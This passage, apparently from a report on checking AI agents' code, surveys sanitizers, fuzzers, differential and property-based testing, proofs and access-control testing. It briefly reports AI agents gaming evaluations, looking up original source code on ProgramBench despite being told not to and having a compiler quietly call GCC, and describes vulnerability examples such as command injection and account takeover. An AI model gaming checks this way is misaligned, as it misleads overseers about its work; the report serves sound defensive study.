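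AddressSanitizer detects Heartbleed only when the false length is large enough to make the copy read past the end of the 17 KB buffer. If an attacker claims 1,000 bytes, the copy stays inside the buffer and can leak only data left there by earlier messages, which AddressSanitizer does not report. A fuzzer can easily trigger the larger reads by putting a large number in the two-byte length field.

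Similar bugs still turn up. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists one in which a malicious DNS server (a machine that looks up web addresses) could make Firefox read past the end of a buffer and leak memory from the browser's most privileged process. To reproduce it, the test had to impersonate the DNS server, which an ordinary file-reading harness would not do.

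### 112 reports about Firefox

People who rely on a sanitizer instead of reading code need to know how often its reports are wrong. LLVM's documentation tells anyone who suspects a false alarm from AddressSanitizer to look again. The best test of its accuracy on an AI system's work comes from early 2026, when Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in Firefox.

The model found its first bug in Mozilla's Firefox browser in twenty minutes. By the time three Anthropic researchers had checked it by hand and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without validating each case. After scanning nearly 6,000 C++ files, they had submitted 112 reports. According to Carlini and colleagues, every one turned out to be a real bug, and they credit AddressSanitizer with separating real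 bugs from false ones the model reported.

If the reports were independent, 112 confirmed out of 112 would put the rate of false reports below about 2.6%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but Mozilla's engineers confirmed the reports. Mozilla also had good reason to be strict, because its earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 read risky code and reported what looked wrong, produced too many false positives to be practical. Mozilla attributes the improvement largely to systems that make the model write a test case and run it.

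AddressSanitizer probably didn't detect all 112 bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 of them as security bugs. The other 90 included failed assertions and logic errors in the browser of a kind that fuzzers had not found before, and other checks must have caught at least some of these. Mozilla had also told Anthropic which kinds of test case it wanted, so the reports had already been filtered.

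A confirmed report may still be unimportant. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when AddressSanitizer shows certain symptoms, such as the use of freed memory, generally without checking whether an attacker could exploit it. This saves time and errs on the side of fixing too much.

The 112 confirmations measure how likely a reported bug is to be real. Someone overseeing an agent's code also wants to know how likely a bug is to be reported. The confirmations don't measure that, because the result would still have been 112 out of 112 if Firefox had thousands of unreported bugs.

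In Firefox 150, released that April, Mozilla fixed another 271 security bugs that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had identified, and rated 180 of them high severity. One had been in the code for 20 years. Another occurred only when a web page had a table of more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number much as the slices did in FFmpeg. Fuzzers had missed it for years. AddressSanitizer had been available throughout, but it can detect an error only when a run triggers it.

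### What is left in memory-safe languages

AddressSanitizer matters less if agents rarely write C or C++. GitHub reported that TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most used language on its site. That ranking covers all contributors, and the mix in agents' pull requests may differ. But all three languages manage memory automatically, so a service like the invoice example would more likely use one of them than C.

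In a memory-safe language, reading index 13 of a 13-byte buffer can't return data from outside the buffer. Python, Java, Go and Rust raise an error, which a fuzzer can detect without a sanitizer. JavaScript and TypeScript return `undefined` and continue running, so a decoder written in TypeScript might produce a broken picture instead of crashing.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent every memory error. Carlini and colleagues point out that Rust lets programmers handle raw memory in blocks marked "unsafe", and that Java and Python also allow it. Claude Mythos Preview found a memory error of this sort in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Such monitors keep cloud customers' systems apart on a shared computer. Software that deals directly with hardware can't avoid handling raw memory. Ordinary business software seldom needs to, although it often calls libraries written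 in C.

Fuzzing still finds crashes in memory-safe languages. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects for running software in data centres, reports in its fuzzing handbook that fuzzing uncovered a bug in the Go language that could have taken down the whole Ethereum network. The handbook also says that most fuzzers for these languages are built on libFuzzer, a fuzzer for C and C++. The search therefore works much as it does for those two languages, but the fuzzer has no way to recognise serious faults that don't end in a crash.

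### Detectors for injected commands

One such fault is command injection. Suppose the invoice service converts logos by passing the operating system's shell a command that includes the uploaded file's name. If a customer names the file "logo.png; delete-everything", the shell may run the text after the semicolon as a second command. The program hasn't misused memory and may not crash.

Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java and related languages, can detect when an input controls which program the code starts. It intercepts calls to the function that starts other programs and checks them for one made-up program name. Ordinary code would never call the function with that name, so a match means the fuzzer's input must have controlled the choice. Jazzer also measures how close each attempt came to the name and uses that as feedback, so it doesn't have to guess the whole name at once.

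Jazzer uses similar traps for other faults. In path traversal, an input such as "../../passwords" leads a program to open a file outside its intended folder, so Jazzer checks whether the program tries to open a planted path. Unsafe deserialization happens when a program rebuilds objects from bytes supplied by a stranger, who can choose what type of object it builds. Jazzer plants a harmless type and reports an error if the program builds an object of that type.

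SystemSan, which Google developed for OSS-Fuzz, monitors a program from outside. It uses the same Linux feature as debuggers to inspect the program's requests to the operating system for signs that an input has reached the shell. It can therefore check C and C++ programs for injection as well.

The published results are mostly individual finds. Google reported in 2022 that SystemSan had found a command injection in TinyGLTF, a library that loads 3D models. A model file could contain a shell command between backticks where the library expected a file name, and opening the file would run the command. Jazzer gained a detector for Log4Shell only after that flaw became public in December 2021. Log4Shell let attackers run code on many Java servers by getting them to log a particular string. The TinyGLTF case is better evidence because the flaw was unknown until SystemSan found it. These tools don't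 yet have results comparable to the 112 Firefox reports, and neither case shows what share of flaws they detect.

Like AddressSanitizer, these detectors are implicit oracles. Their rule for commands is that an untrusted file shouldn't determine what the computer runs. Someone would have to switch the detector off for exceptions such as build tools, which run commands from a configuration file by design. The rule for files is also quite coarse. A path-traversal detector can flag the invoice service opening a file outside its invoice folder, but it would miss the service opening another customer's invoice, which is inside that folder.

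## How differential and property-based tests check for wrong output

The tax fault in the invoice service breaks no rule about memory or shell commands, so no sanitizer or injection detector would report a bill that is a cent short. An automated check can catch it only if it has a source for the right total. Suppose the firm is replacing an older billing program that its accountant trusts. Instead of working out a million bills by hand, the firm can run the same million orders through both programs and look only at those where the totals differ. The order described earlier, with three items at $1.02, would be among them.

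### Comparing compilers

This is differential testing, and its best-known successes are with compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a machine can run. Many groups make compilers for the language C, and on a valid program they should all agree. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used it:

1. A generator writes a random C program.
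2. Several compilers translate the program, and the test machines run the results.
3. If the compiler under test crashes or never finishes, the system saves the program. If one of the other compilers does so, the system discards it, because finding a competitor's bugs is not the aim.
4. If everything finishes, the system compares the outputs. It saves the program if they differ and discards it otherwise.
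5. Engineers shrink each saved program to the shortest version that still shows the difference, and then decide whether it reveals a bug.

Most of the work goes into the generator. McKeeman's team generated tests at seven levels. The lowest level produced random characters, which seldom got past the part of the compiler that splits text into words, and the highest produced programs that compile, run and resemble real code. Even tests at the lower levels found bugs. One compiler couldn't read a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros, and another rejected the legal expression `1==1==1`.

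Differences can also be false alarms. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. When McKeeman's system found a difference, it generated the same program again with a check around every arithmetic operation. If a check showed that the program had gone outside the standard, the system discarded the test.

McKeeman found it harder to get people to use the results. Developers with a backlog of customer complaints did not want an automated tester adding to it, and the computer scientist Tony Hoare told the group, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman concluded that the method suits software that already has few known errors. These objections would be weaker if a coding agent could fix bugs as fast as the tester reports them.

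In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing compilers already in use with Csmith, a generator from the University of Utah, and reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

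Each C program that Csmith generates ends by printing a checksum of its variables, so testers can compare two runs by comparing two numbers. Csmith has no way to compute the correct checksum in advance, so testers use three or more compilers and suspect any whose result is in the minority. For this comparison to be meaningful, the programs must avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, and must not depend on another 52 where a compiler may choose among several results. Csmith grew to 40,000 lines of code to meet these requirements.

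Adding Csmith's programs to the test suites for GCC and LLVM barely increased code coverage. The suites already ran most of the same code, but not with the unusual combinations of features that triggered bugs. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test, so in their experience a majority vote among compilers was reliable. They suspected this was because different compilers represent programs internally in quite different ways.

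### A C compiler written by agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a test of unsupervised coding in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler in Rust. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could build a working Linux kernel.

The kernel was difficult because it was a single enormous test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. To get them unstuck, Carlini used GCC as a reference. A new harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files built by the agents' compiler. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down the faulty ones. Each agent could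 then work on a different bug. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding those took a further search.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites, but when someone later tested it with Csmith, it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs. It also failed on 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a related generator that can compute what each of its programs should print. After seeing those results, Regehr (2026), whose research group made both tools, investigated how wrong the compiler was. One failing program, once shortened, did little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3.

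Regehr gave each shortened program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM as references and no other guidance. After 11 fixes, neither generator could find a mistranslation in an overnight run of about 200,000 tests. Regehr doesn't know whether the fixes are good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and writes, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." (Vibe coding means having an AI write code without reading it closely.)

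This is close to the oversight that a firm with too much code to read would want. An expert who never studied the compiler found serious errors in it, had an agent repair them and obtained good evidence that the repairs worked. But the expert had spent years on the test generators, and two excellent reference compilers were free. Codex also went badly wrong once, when a shortened program contained undefined behaviour and so had no right answer. Regehr noticed and discarded the change, but a less experienced overseer might have kept it.

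The evidence covers only the part of C that the generators produce. In 2011, Csmith didn't generate strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, among other things, and Regehr has no doubt that the compiler has more bugs outside the tools' scope. Most of the 11 bugs were basic misreadings of the C standard, and Regehr doesn't think Csmith ever found one like them in GCC.

An agent may also make its program depend on the reference program. To start Linux on ordinary PCs, the agents' compiler needed to produce 16-bit code that fits in 32 KB. Its output took more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for that step, which Carlini describes as cheating. Comparing the two compilers on that step would show perfect agreement only because GCC produced both outputs.

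### Rebuilt programs and rival patches

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta and two universities, tests AI agents by comparing the programs they write with a reference program. It uses 200 open-source programs, including FFmpeg and the database SQLite, with the source code removed. An agent gets the working program and its instructions and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can run the original any number of times but can't inspect its internals.

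Another agent made the tests for grading the result beforehand, by running the original program on many inputs and recording its behavior. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, about 770 for a typical program, and the agent being graded never sees them. The designers ran the tests on a dummy program and dropped those it passed, because a test that any program can pass is useless for grading.

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of the nine models in the study passed every test for a single program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The grading method will stay useful for longer because nobody has to specify what FFmpeg should do. However, it treats the original program as correct, so an agent that fixes an old bug may fail a test it would have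 passed by copying the bug.

The hidden tests run an average of 79.7% of the original programs' lines, according to *SpecFirst* (2026), a study of agents on the same benchmark. About a fifth of the code therefore has no recorded behaviour to compare against. Borrowing was also a problem here. When the designers gave agents internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of the four models on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on roughly half the tasks, and the designers cut off internet access.

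Most agents change existing software rather than rebuild it, so the natural comparison is with a change that a person wrote. In SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, models try to fix real bugs in Python projects, and a fix counts as correct if it passes certain tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) compared passing fixes with the developers' own in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* Their tool, PatchDiff, generates tests on which the two versions behave differently.

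It found a difference in 29.6% of the fixes. Some differences came from similar code that diverged in small ways, and others from an AI fix that changed more than the human one. Wang and colleagues inspected the differing fixes by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong, or about 8% of all the fixes that had passed. For most of the rest, it was unclear whether the AI's version was a mistake, because a bug report rarely specifies every detail of how the program should behave after the fix. C compilers can be checked against a long language standard, but with ordinary software a person often has to decide which behavior is correct.

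OpenAI helped popularise the benchmark with a filtered version, SWE-bench Verified, but stopped using it in February 2026. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leaking of answers into models' training data.

### Comparing several AI-written versions

The small firm may have no old billing program or human-written version to compare against, but it could give an agent the same request five times and compare the resulting programs. If they disagree about an invoice, at least one is wrong, assuming the request allows only one right answer.

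Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measurement. Let *E* be the chance that a program from the model gives a wrong answer on a random input. Let *I*, the incoherence, be the chance that two programs written separately from the same request give different answers. Two right answers can't differ, so every disagreement involves at least one error. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most 2*E*. Therefore

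*I* ≤ 2*E*, or *E* ≥ *I*/2

Anyone can estimate *I* by running the programs, without knowing the correct outputs. If two versions disagree on 10% of orders, the model's error rate on this task is at least 5%. On the average task in the experiments, the method identified about two thirds of the incorrect programs and raised no false alarms. It also ranked models in nearly the same order as tests with known answers did.

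Incoherence gives only a lower bound on error. If all five programs make the same mistake, incoherence is zero and the firm doesn't detect the mistake. How much this matters depends on how often the programs make the same mistakes.

Suppose two versions are each wrong on 5% of orders. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of orders. If two wrong totals match by chance a fifth of the time, the versions agree on a wrong total for 0.05% of orders, and comparing them misses those errors. If instead half of each version's errors are shared because both misread the request in the same way, they agree on a wrong total for 2.5% of orders, fifty times as many.

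| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Orders where both give the same wrong total | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Orders where the totals differ | 9.7% | about 5% |
| Lowest error rate consistent with the differences | 4.85% | about 2.5% |
| True error rate of each version | 5% | 5% |

With a million orders a year, the firm would send 500 undetected wrong bills in the first case and 25,000 in the second. It would also have less warning in the second case, because the versions disagree less often and so look more accurate than they are.

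Programmers working separately can make mistakes that cause their programs to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found this in a 1986 study of whether separate teams make independent mistakes, as engineers had assumed when they hoped that running several versions of a critical program side by side would make it very safe. Programmers at two universities, working apart, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of those inputs, and eight failed together on a couple of them. This was far more than independence could explain, and it happened because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong.

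The Utah group noted that, by contrast, they saw nothing like this with C compilers. The compilers they tested came from long-established teams and had very different internals. Two programs that one model writes from the same short request have much less reason to differ.

The evidence on language models points the same way. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared mistakes in programming-contest solutions by people and by models. When plotted, the models' error patterns clustered tightly, while the human ones were widely scattered. The plot doesn't give the share of wrong answers that would match, which the firm would need for the table above, and contest problems have precise statements, unlike most requests to an agent. Still, the clustering suggests that the table's independent column is optimistic.

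Tests that models write have a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues found that models' solutions easily passed tests from the same model, and that tests built mainly from models' output often missed the mistakes people make. Writing more of them helps only up to a point. If a single test has an average chance *p* of exposing a faulty program, and the tests' results have an average correlation *ρ* with each other, they estimate that the detection rate levels off near

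1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*)

With *p* at 5% and *ρ* at 0.02, the ceiling is about 92%, no matter how many tests the firm runs. Tests from one source often cover the same situations, so the thousandth test adds very little.

Ma and colleagues got better results by showing a model both correct solutions and people's failed attempts, and having it design tests around the differences. These tests caught a typical wrong solution about 91% of the time, but caught every known wrong solution for only a third of the problems. For the invoice service, it would probably help to use models from different companies and have a person word the request differently for each. This wouldn't help with the tax if nobody told the models how the accountant rounds, because they might all round line by line.

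### Rules instead of right answers

Sometimes people don't know the right output but do know something that must be true of it. For a compression program, which makes files smaller, the obvious rule is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x* for every file *x*

In property-based testing, an engineer writes this rule once, and a tool generates thousands of files and checks the rule on each. When a file fails, the tool usually tries to find a smaller one that also fails, so the engineer might get a file of two zero bytes to debug instead of a long jumble. A fuzzer can check the same rule if its harness stops the program whenever the two files differ.

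The rule catches many bugs, since almost any mistake in the compressor or decompressor will garble some file. But a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged also satisfies it, and so does a pair of functions with matching mistakes, such as writing two numbers in the wrong order and reading them back in that order. Such a pair would work together but produce files that no other program could open. The engineer can add a rule that a long run of identical bytes must get shorter, and use differential testing to check that an established program can open the results.

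Metamorphic testing, which Barr and colleagues list as one answer to the oracle problem, uses rules that relate two or more runs of a program. For example, compression programs often have a setting that trades speed for size. Changing it should change the compressed file but not the decompressed output, and a tester can check this without knowing anything about the original file.

The same idea exposes the tax fault. The bill should be the same whether three identical items are listed on one line or on three. With three $1.02 items on one line, the agent's code calculates 20% of $3.06 and rounds it to $0.61. With the items on separate lines, it rounds $0.204 down to $0.20 three times and charges $0.60. The difference reveals the fault without the tester having to know which bill is right. But someone had to think of the rule, and it holds only because this firm rounds once per invoice. For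 a firm that rounds every line on purpose, the test would raise false alarms.

Agents can propose rules too. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, inferred properties each function should have, wrote and ran the tests, and reconsidered any failure before reporting it. One bug it found was in NumPy, a numerical library, where a function that draws random numbers from an always-positive distribution sometimes returned negative ones.

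When the researchers reviewed the reports by hand, 56% described real bugs, and they would have sent 32% to the maintainers. At 56%, a maintainer would spend nearly half the time on false reports. Ranking the reports by score raised the share of real bugs to 86% among the top 21. All 112 of the Firefox reports described earlier were real, but the two results don't fairly compare the models. A read outside a buffer is almost always an error, whereas an agent that infers a property may have misunderstood what the function is for.

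### Testing a rule and proving it

Even a billion tests of the compression rule would cover a tiny part of the inputs it applies to, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different files of just 16 bytes. A proof of the rule covers all of them. People can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language that also supports mathematical proofs. A computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

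Ten AI agents used Lean to build and verify lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that the rule above holds for all data smaller than a gigabyte at every compression setting. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used tools including AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

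After 105,823,818 runs, fuzzing had found no memory fault in the verified code, but it had found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on to reserve memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. If the size given in a file is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the addition wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to trigger the bug, which was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

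The other bug was in lean-zip itself, in the part that opens ZIP archives. It uses the size listed in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes makes it run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved nothing about this part of the program.

The proofs deserve less credit for the clean result than they might seem to, because Lean's automatic memory management already prevents most of the errors that AddressSanitizer detects. The theorem is about getting the right data back, which a fuzzer that checks for crashes and memory errors doesn't test. The experiment is stronger evidence that the bugs were in code the proofs assumed to be correct or didn't cover.

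Csmith led to much the same finding years earlier with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it for about six years of processor time and found no optimisation errors of the kind they had found in every other compiler. They did find wrong-code bugs, including six in the part that first reads the C program, which the proof did not cover. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of that part.

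A proof can greatly reduce how much someone overseeing agents has to read. The theorem about lean-zip is four lines long, and a person who reads Lean can check that it expresses the right rule without reading the compression code or the proof. But they would have to look elsewhere to discover that the archive reader had no theorems.

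## Why logic flaws and information exposure escape

Suppose Alder and Birch are two companies that use the invoice service, and invoice 1042 belongs to Birch. When Birch requests it, the agent's code returns the same page that a correct version would. The two versions differ only when Alder requests invoice 1042, and even then the faulty one does nothing that a sanitizer could detect. It reads an existing record from a database it has permission to use and returns a well-formed page.

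A tester who saw only that page couldn't tell that anything was wrong, because the fault is that Alder received it. The code contains no rule about who should receive which invoice, because a programmer would have put that rule in the missing check. As Carlini and colleagues point out, fuzzers have trouble with logic flaws in general because the program never does anything they can recognise as forbidden.

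### Code that works but isn't secure

Two benchmarks measure how often AI-written code passes ordinary tests but still has a security flaw. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, combining 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. In each task, a model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Testers check whether it works and then attack it with exploits that security experts wrote in advance. In early 2025, the exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs from the average model.

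In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the tasks for their benchmark, SusVibes, from the history of real Python projects:

1. They found a change that had fixed a known vulnerability in some feature, and went back to the version just before it.
2. They used an AI agent to remove the feature and write a request for it. The request described what the feature should do but not how to make it secure.
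3. The agent under test wrote the feature again.
4. They ran the project's functional tests, followed by security tests based on those that came with the original fix.

The 186 tasks cover 79 kinds of weakness. Claude 4 Sonnet, using the SWE-agent program, passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks, the best result in the study. It passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%. Telling the agent which kind of weakness to avoid raised that figure to 15.1%.

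Newer models do better. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, tests models on its own extended version of SusVibes. The highest security score in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* through May 2026 was 24%. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that in September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.4% on security and 87.2% on functionality, while GPT-6 Astra scored 34.1% and 82.1%. Of Fable 5.1's 156 solutions that passed the functional tests, 89 (57%) still had the flaw.

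These scores exclude solutions that the models seemed to have memorised. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) puts Fable 5.1's security score at 41.3% with those included. Endor Labs has an interest in showing that agents need security tools. The tasks are also harder than average, because each one comes from code where a human programmer once made a security mistake. An agent's failure rate on ordinary work is probably lower.

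Veracode, another security vendor, found less improvement. According to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average pass rate on its own security tests is 56% across more than 100 models and has not changed in four years. The best model in its 2026 tests, GPT-5.5, scored 68%.

In SusVibes, running the code revealed the flaws. The average task had 67 functional tests and three or four security tests, and the security tests caught flaws that the functional tests missed. But the security tests exist because somebody had already discovered the original vulnerability, and a firm with new code from an agent has no such tests.

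### Flaws by type

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) give the most detailed count by type in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, 96% of them web applications. They then audited 200 web applications chosen at random from those live on the internet.

AI agents read the code and produced 11,150 reports, which the researchers merged into 2,125 distinct candidates. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers reviewed these and confirmed 1,186. At least one flaw turned up in 182 of the 200 applications.

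| Type of flaw | Flaws | Share of flaws | Applications affected | Would a generic tool notice? (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% | Rarely |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% | Sometimes, with injection detectors |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% | Rarely |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 9.4% | 36.5% | Rarely |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 9.1% | 36.5% | Rarely |
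| Supply chain failures | 73 | 6.2% | 28.0% | Rarely |
| Security logging failures | 64 | 5.4% | 28.5% | Rarely |
| Insecure design | 62 | 5.2% | 25.0% | Rarely |
| Mishandled exceptions | 41 | 3.5% | 16.0% | Often |
| Data integrity failures | 12 | 1.0% | 6.0% | Rarely |

The last column is a rough estimate based on what each category usually contains, not a measurement. If every mishandled exception caused a visible failure, a fuzzer that detects only crashes and errors could catch about 3.5% of these flaws. Adding detectors for injected commands would raise the figure to about 20% if they caught every injection flaw, but they would probably miss some, because nearly half are in code that runs in the user's browser. Counting only the backend injection flaws, the figure is about 12%. So between 80% and 97% of the flaws would probably produce nothing a generic tool could detect. The proportion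 would be lower for programs written in C, where memory errors are common.

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), the static scanner Semgrep often reported injection flaws, unsafe format strings and passwords written into the code, all of which have recognisable patterns in the source. A missing ownership check often has no such pattern, so scanner counts are a poor guide to how common these omissions are.

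Deng and colleagues traced 658 of the 1,186 flaws (55.5%) to a necessary security requirement that the user had never stated. Others came from unfinished work, including two flaws that would not stop a demonstration from working. In one live application, the sign-in code looked up the user's email address and logged them in without checking the password, and a comment said that password checking would be added later. In another, an agent added a check to new parts of the service but left 11 older entry points unprotected.

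### Three exposures

Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a description, reported more than eight million users in early 2026. Deng and colleagues describe a vulnerability in the databases behind sites that Lovable generated, officially recorded as CVE-2025-48757 and rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The databases' row-level security rules, which control which rows each user may read or change, were too weak, so attackers could access users' data without logging in. Ordinary users would have had little reason to notice, because a database with loose rules still answers every legitimate request correctly.

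In their own audit, Deng and colleagues found a live platform for healthcare providers that exposed a large volume of customer information because of broken access control. They also found a command injection flaw that gave an attacker full control of the platform's backend. An injection detector might have caught the command injection flaw, but catching the access control flaw would have required a rule about who may read whose records.

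The third exposure came from a fault in the packaging configuration, which determines what goes into a release. *VibeGuard* (2026) discusses this leak from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose lead developer had said in late 2025 that the tool wrote all of their contributions to it. The application code was correct, so fuzzing the program could not have found the fault, although a script that inspected the finished package might have.

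### Comparing two runs

Computer scientists have an exact definition of a program that doesn't leak. A program satisfies noninterference if changing secret data never changes what an unentitled user observes. Let *O*(*s*, *x*) be everything Alder can observe when the secret data is *s* and Alder sends the requests *x*. The condition is

*O*(*s*₁, *x*) = *O*(*s*₂, *x*) for all secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂ and all requests *x*

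A single run can't show that a program violates this condition, because the condition compares two. A page that shows Alder a total of $500 might be Alder's own invoice. To test the invoice service, an engineer would do the following:

1. Set up a database in which invoice 1041 belongs to Alder and invoice 1042 belongs to Birch, with a total of $500.
2. Log in as Alder, request both invoices and save everything that comes back.
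3. Restore the original database and change only the total on Birch's invoice, to $900.
4. Send the same requests as Alder and compare the results with the first run.

A correct service returns Alder's invoice and a refusal in both runs. The agent's service returns a page showing $500 in the first run and $900 in the second. A simple text comparison finds the difference, and nobody has to specify what the right page looks like. Unlike differential testing, this method needs only one program, which it runs on two versions of the secret data.

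Another pair of runs could test whether Alder can learn whether an invoice exists. The engineer would leave invoice 1042 in place for one run and delete it for the other. If the service returns "forbidden" in the first run and "not found" in the second, Alder can work out which invoice numbers are in use without seeing any invoices.

The comparison can raise false alarms. Web pages often include the time or a random token, which change from run to run, so the engineer has to freeze the clock and fix the random numbers. Some real differences are also acceptable. If the service numbers invoices in order, an extra invoice for Birch changes the number on Alder's next one, which reveals a little about how much business the firm does. Even a login page violates strict noninterference, because whether a guess succeeds depends on the secret password. Somebody has to list the exceptions the firm will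 allow.

A failed comparison proves that information leaked, but a successful one covers only the data the test changed and the requests Alder sent. For example, a test that changes only Birch's total would not reveal that the service leaks Birch's address.

### Markers, labels and replayed requests

Engineers can avoid the second run by planting a marker. They put a long random string in Birch's address, log in as Alder, send many requests and search every response for it. The string would almost never appear by chance, so a match is strong evidence of a leak.

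Engineers can find the invoice service's fourth fault the same way, by giving a test user a recognisable access token and searching the log for it after one visit. Logs can themselves be exposed. Compagna describes a flaw in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, that let anyone on the network read its error log without logging in. The flaw became a task in the benchmark, and Fable 5.1 was the only model tested that wrote a secure version.

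A search for the marker misses data that the program has transformed. One application in Deng and colleagues' audit stored users' secret tokens in the browser after "encrypting" them with base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. The engineers could search for the base64 form too, but they can't anticipate every transformation. For example, if the service added Birch's total to a figure on Alder's page, the marker in Birch's address would not appear there.

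Taint tracking handles more of these cases by labelling data inside the running program. The total on Birch's invoice gets a "Birch" label, and so does anything the program calculates from it. Before the service sends a page to Alder, the tracker checks it for Birch's label. This works even if the program has encoded the total or added it to something else.

Labels can still get lost when a program uses secret data to make a decision. Suppose the service shows Alder a red banner whenever Birch is late with a payment. The banner tells Alder that Birch is late, even though it contains none of Birch's data. A stricter tracker would label everything that depends on such a decision, but it would then label so much data that many of its reports would be false alarms.

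Replaying requests is a simpler way to find the missing ownership check than either method. A tool records what Birch's browser sends during a normal session, then sends the same requests with Alder's login. If Alder gets Birch's invoice, the check is missing. Sending the requests with no login would test for unprotected entry points like the 11 in Deng and colleagues' example.

The tool also needs to identify which pages are meant to be shared. Alder and Birch are both allowed to see the price list, so an identical response there is correct. The popular security tools ZAP and Burp Suite solve this by having the user list which functions each kind of account may use (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025, *BACFuzz*).

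### Fuzzing for broken access control

Dharmaadi and colleagues built a fuzzer, also called BACFuzz, that works out most of that list by itself. It tests web applications written in the language PHP:

1. It logs in with an account for each role, such as administrator and ordinary user, browses the site and records the requests that each role's pages produce.
2. A language model picks out the parts of each request that seem to refer to a record or function, such as an invoice number.
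3. The fuzzer sends administrators' requests from a lower account. It also takes requests that the lower account may make and replaces the record numbers with ones that it saw under another role.
4. It watches the commands that the application sends to its database. If a forbidden record number appears in one, the application has probably acted on the request.
5. It repeats the test with other values, up to about ten times, to rule out a coincidence.

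The fuzzer watches the database because an application's replies can be misleading. Dharmaadi and colleagues studied one flaw in a WordPress online-shop plugin with about 20,000 users. Its customer form included a hidden customer number, normally set to 0 to indicate a new customer. Changing it to 1 overwrote the details of user 1. A shop manager could use this to replace an administrator's email address, request a password reset and take over the site. But the plugin reported success even when no user had the submitted number and nothing had changed.

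Dharmaadi and colleagues ran BACFuzz on 20 applications for up to two days each. It detected 16 of 17 known flaws and found 26 new ones, and they describe its false-positive rate as low. The 26 new flaws are the better evidence, because the researchers had studied most of the known ones while designing the tool. An earlier static analysis had found no flaws of this type in three of the applications.

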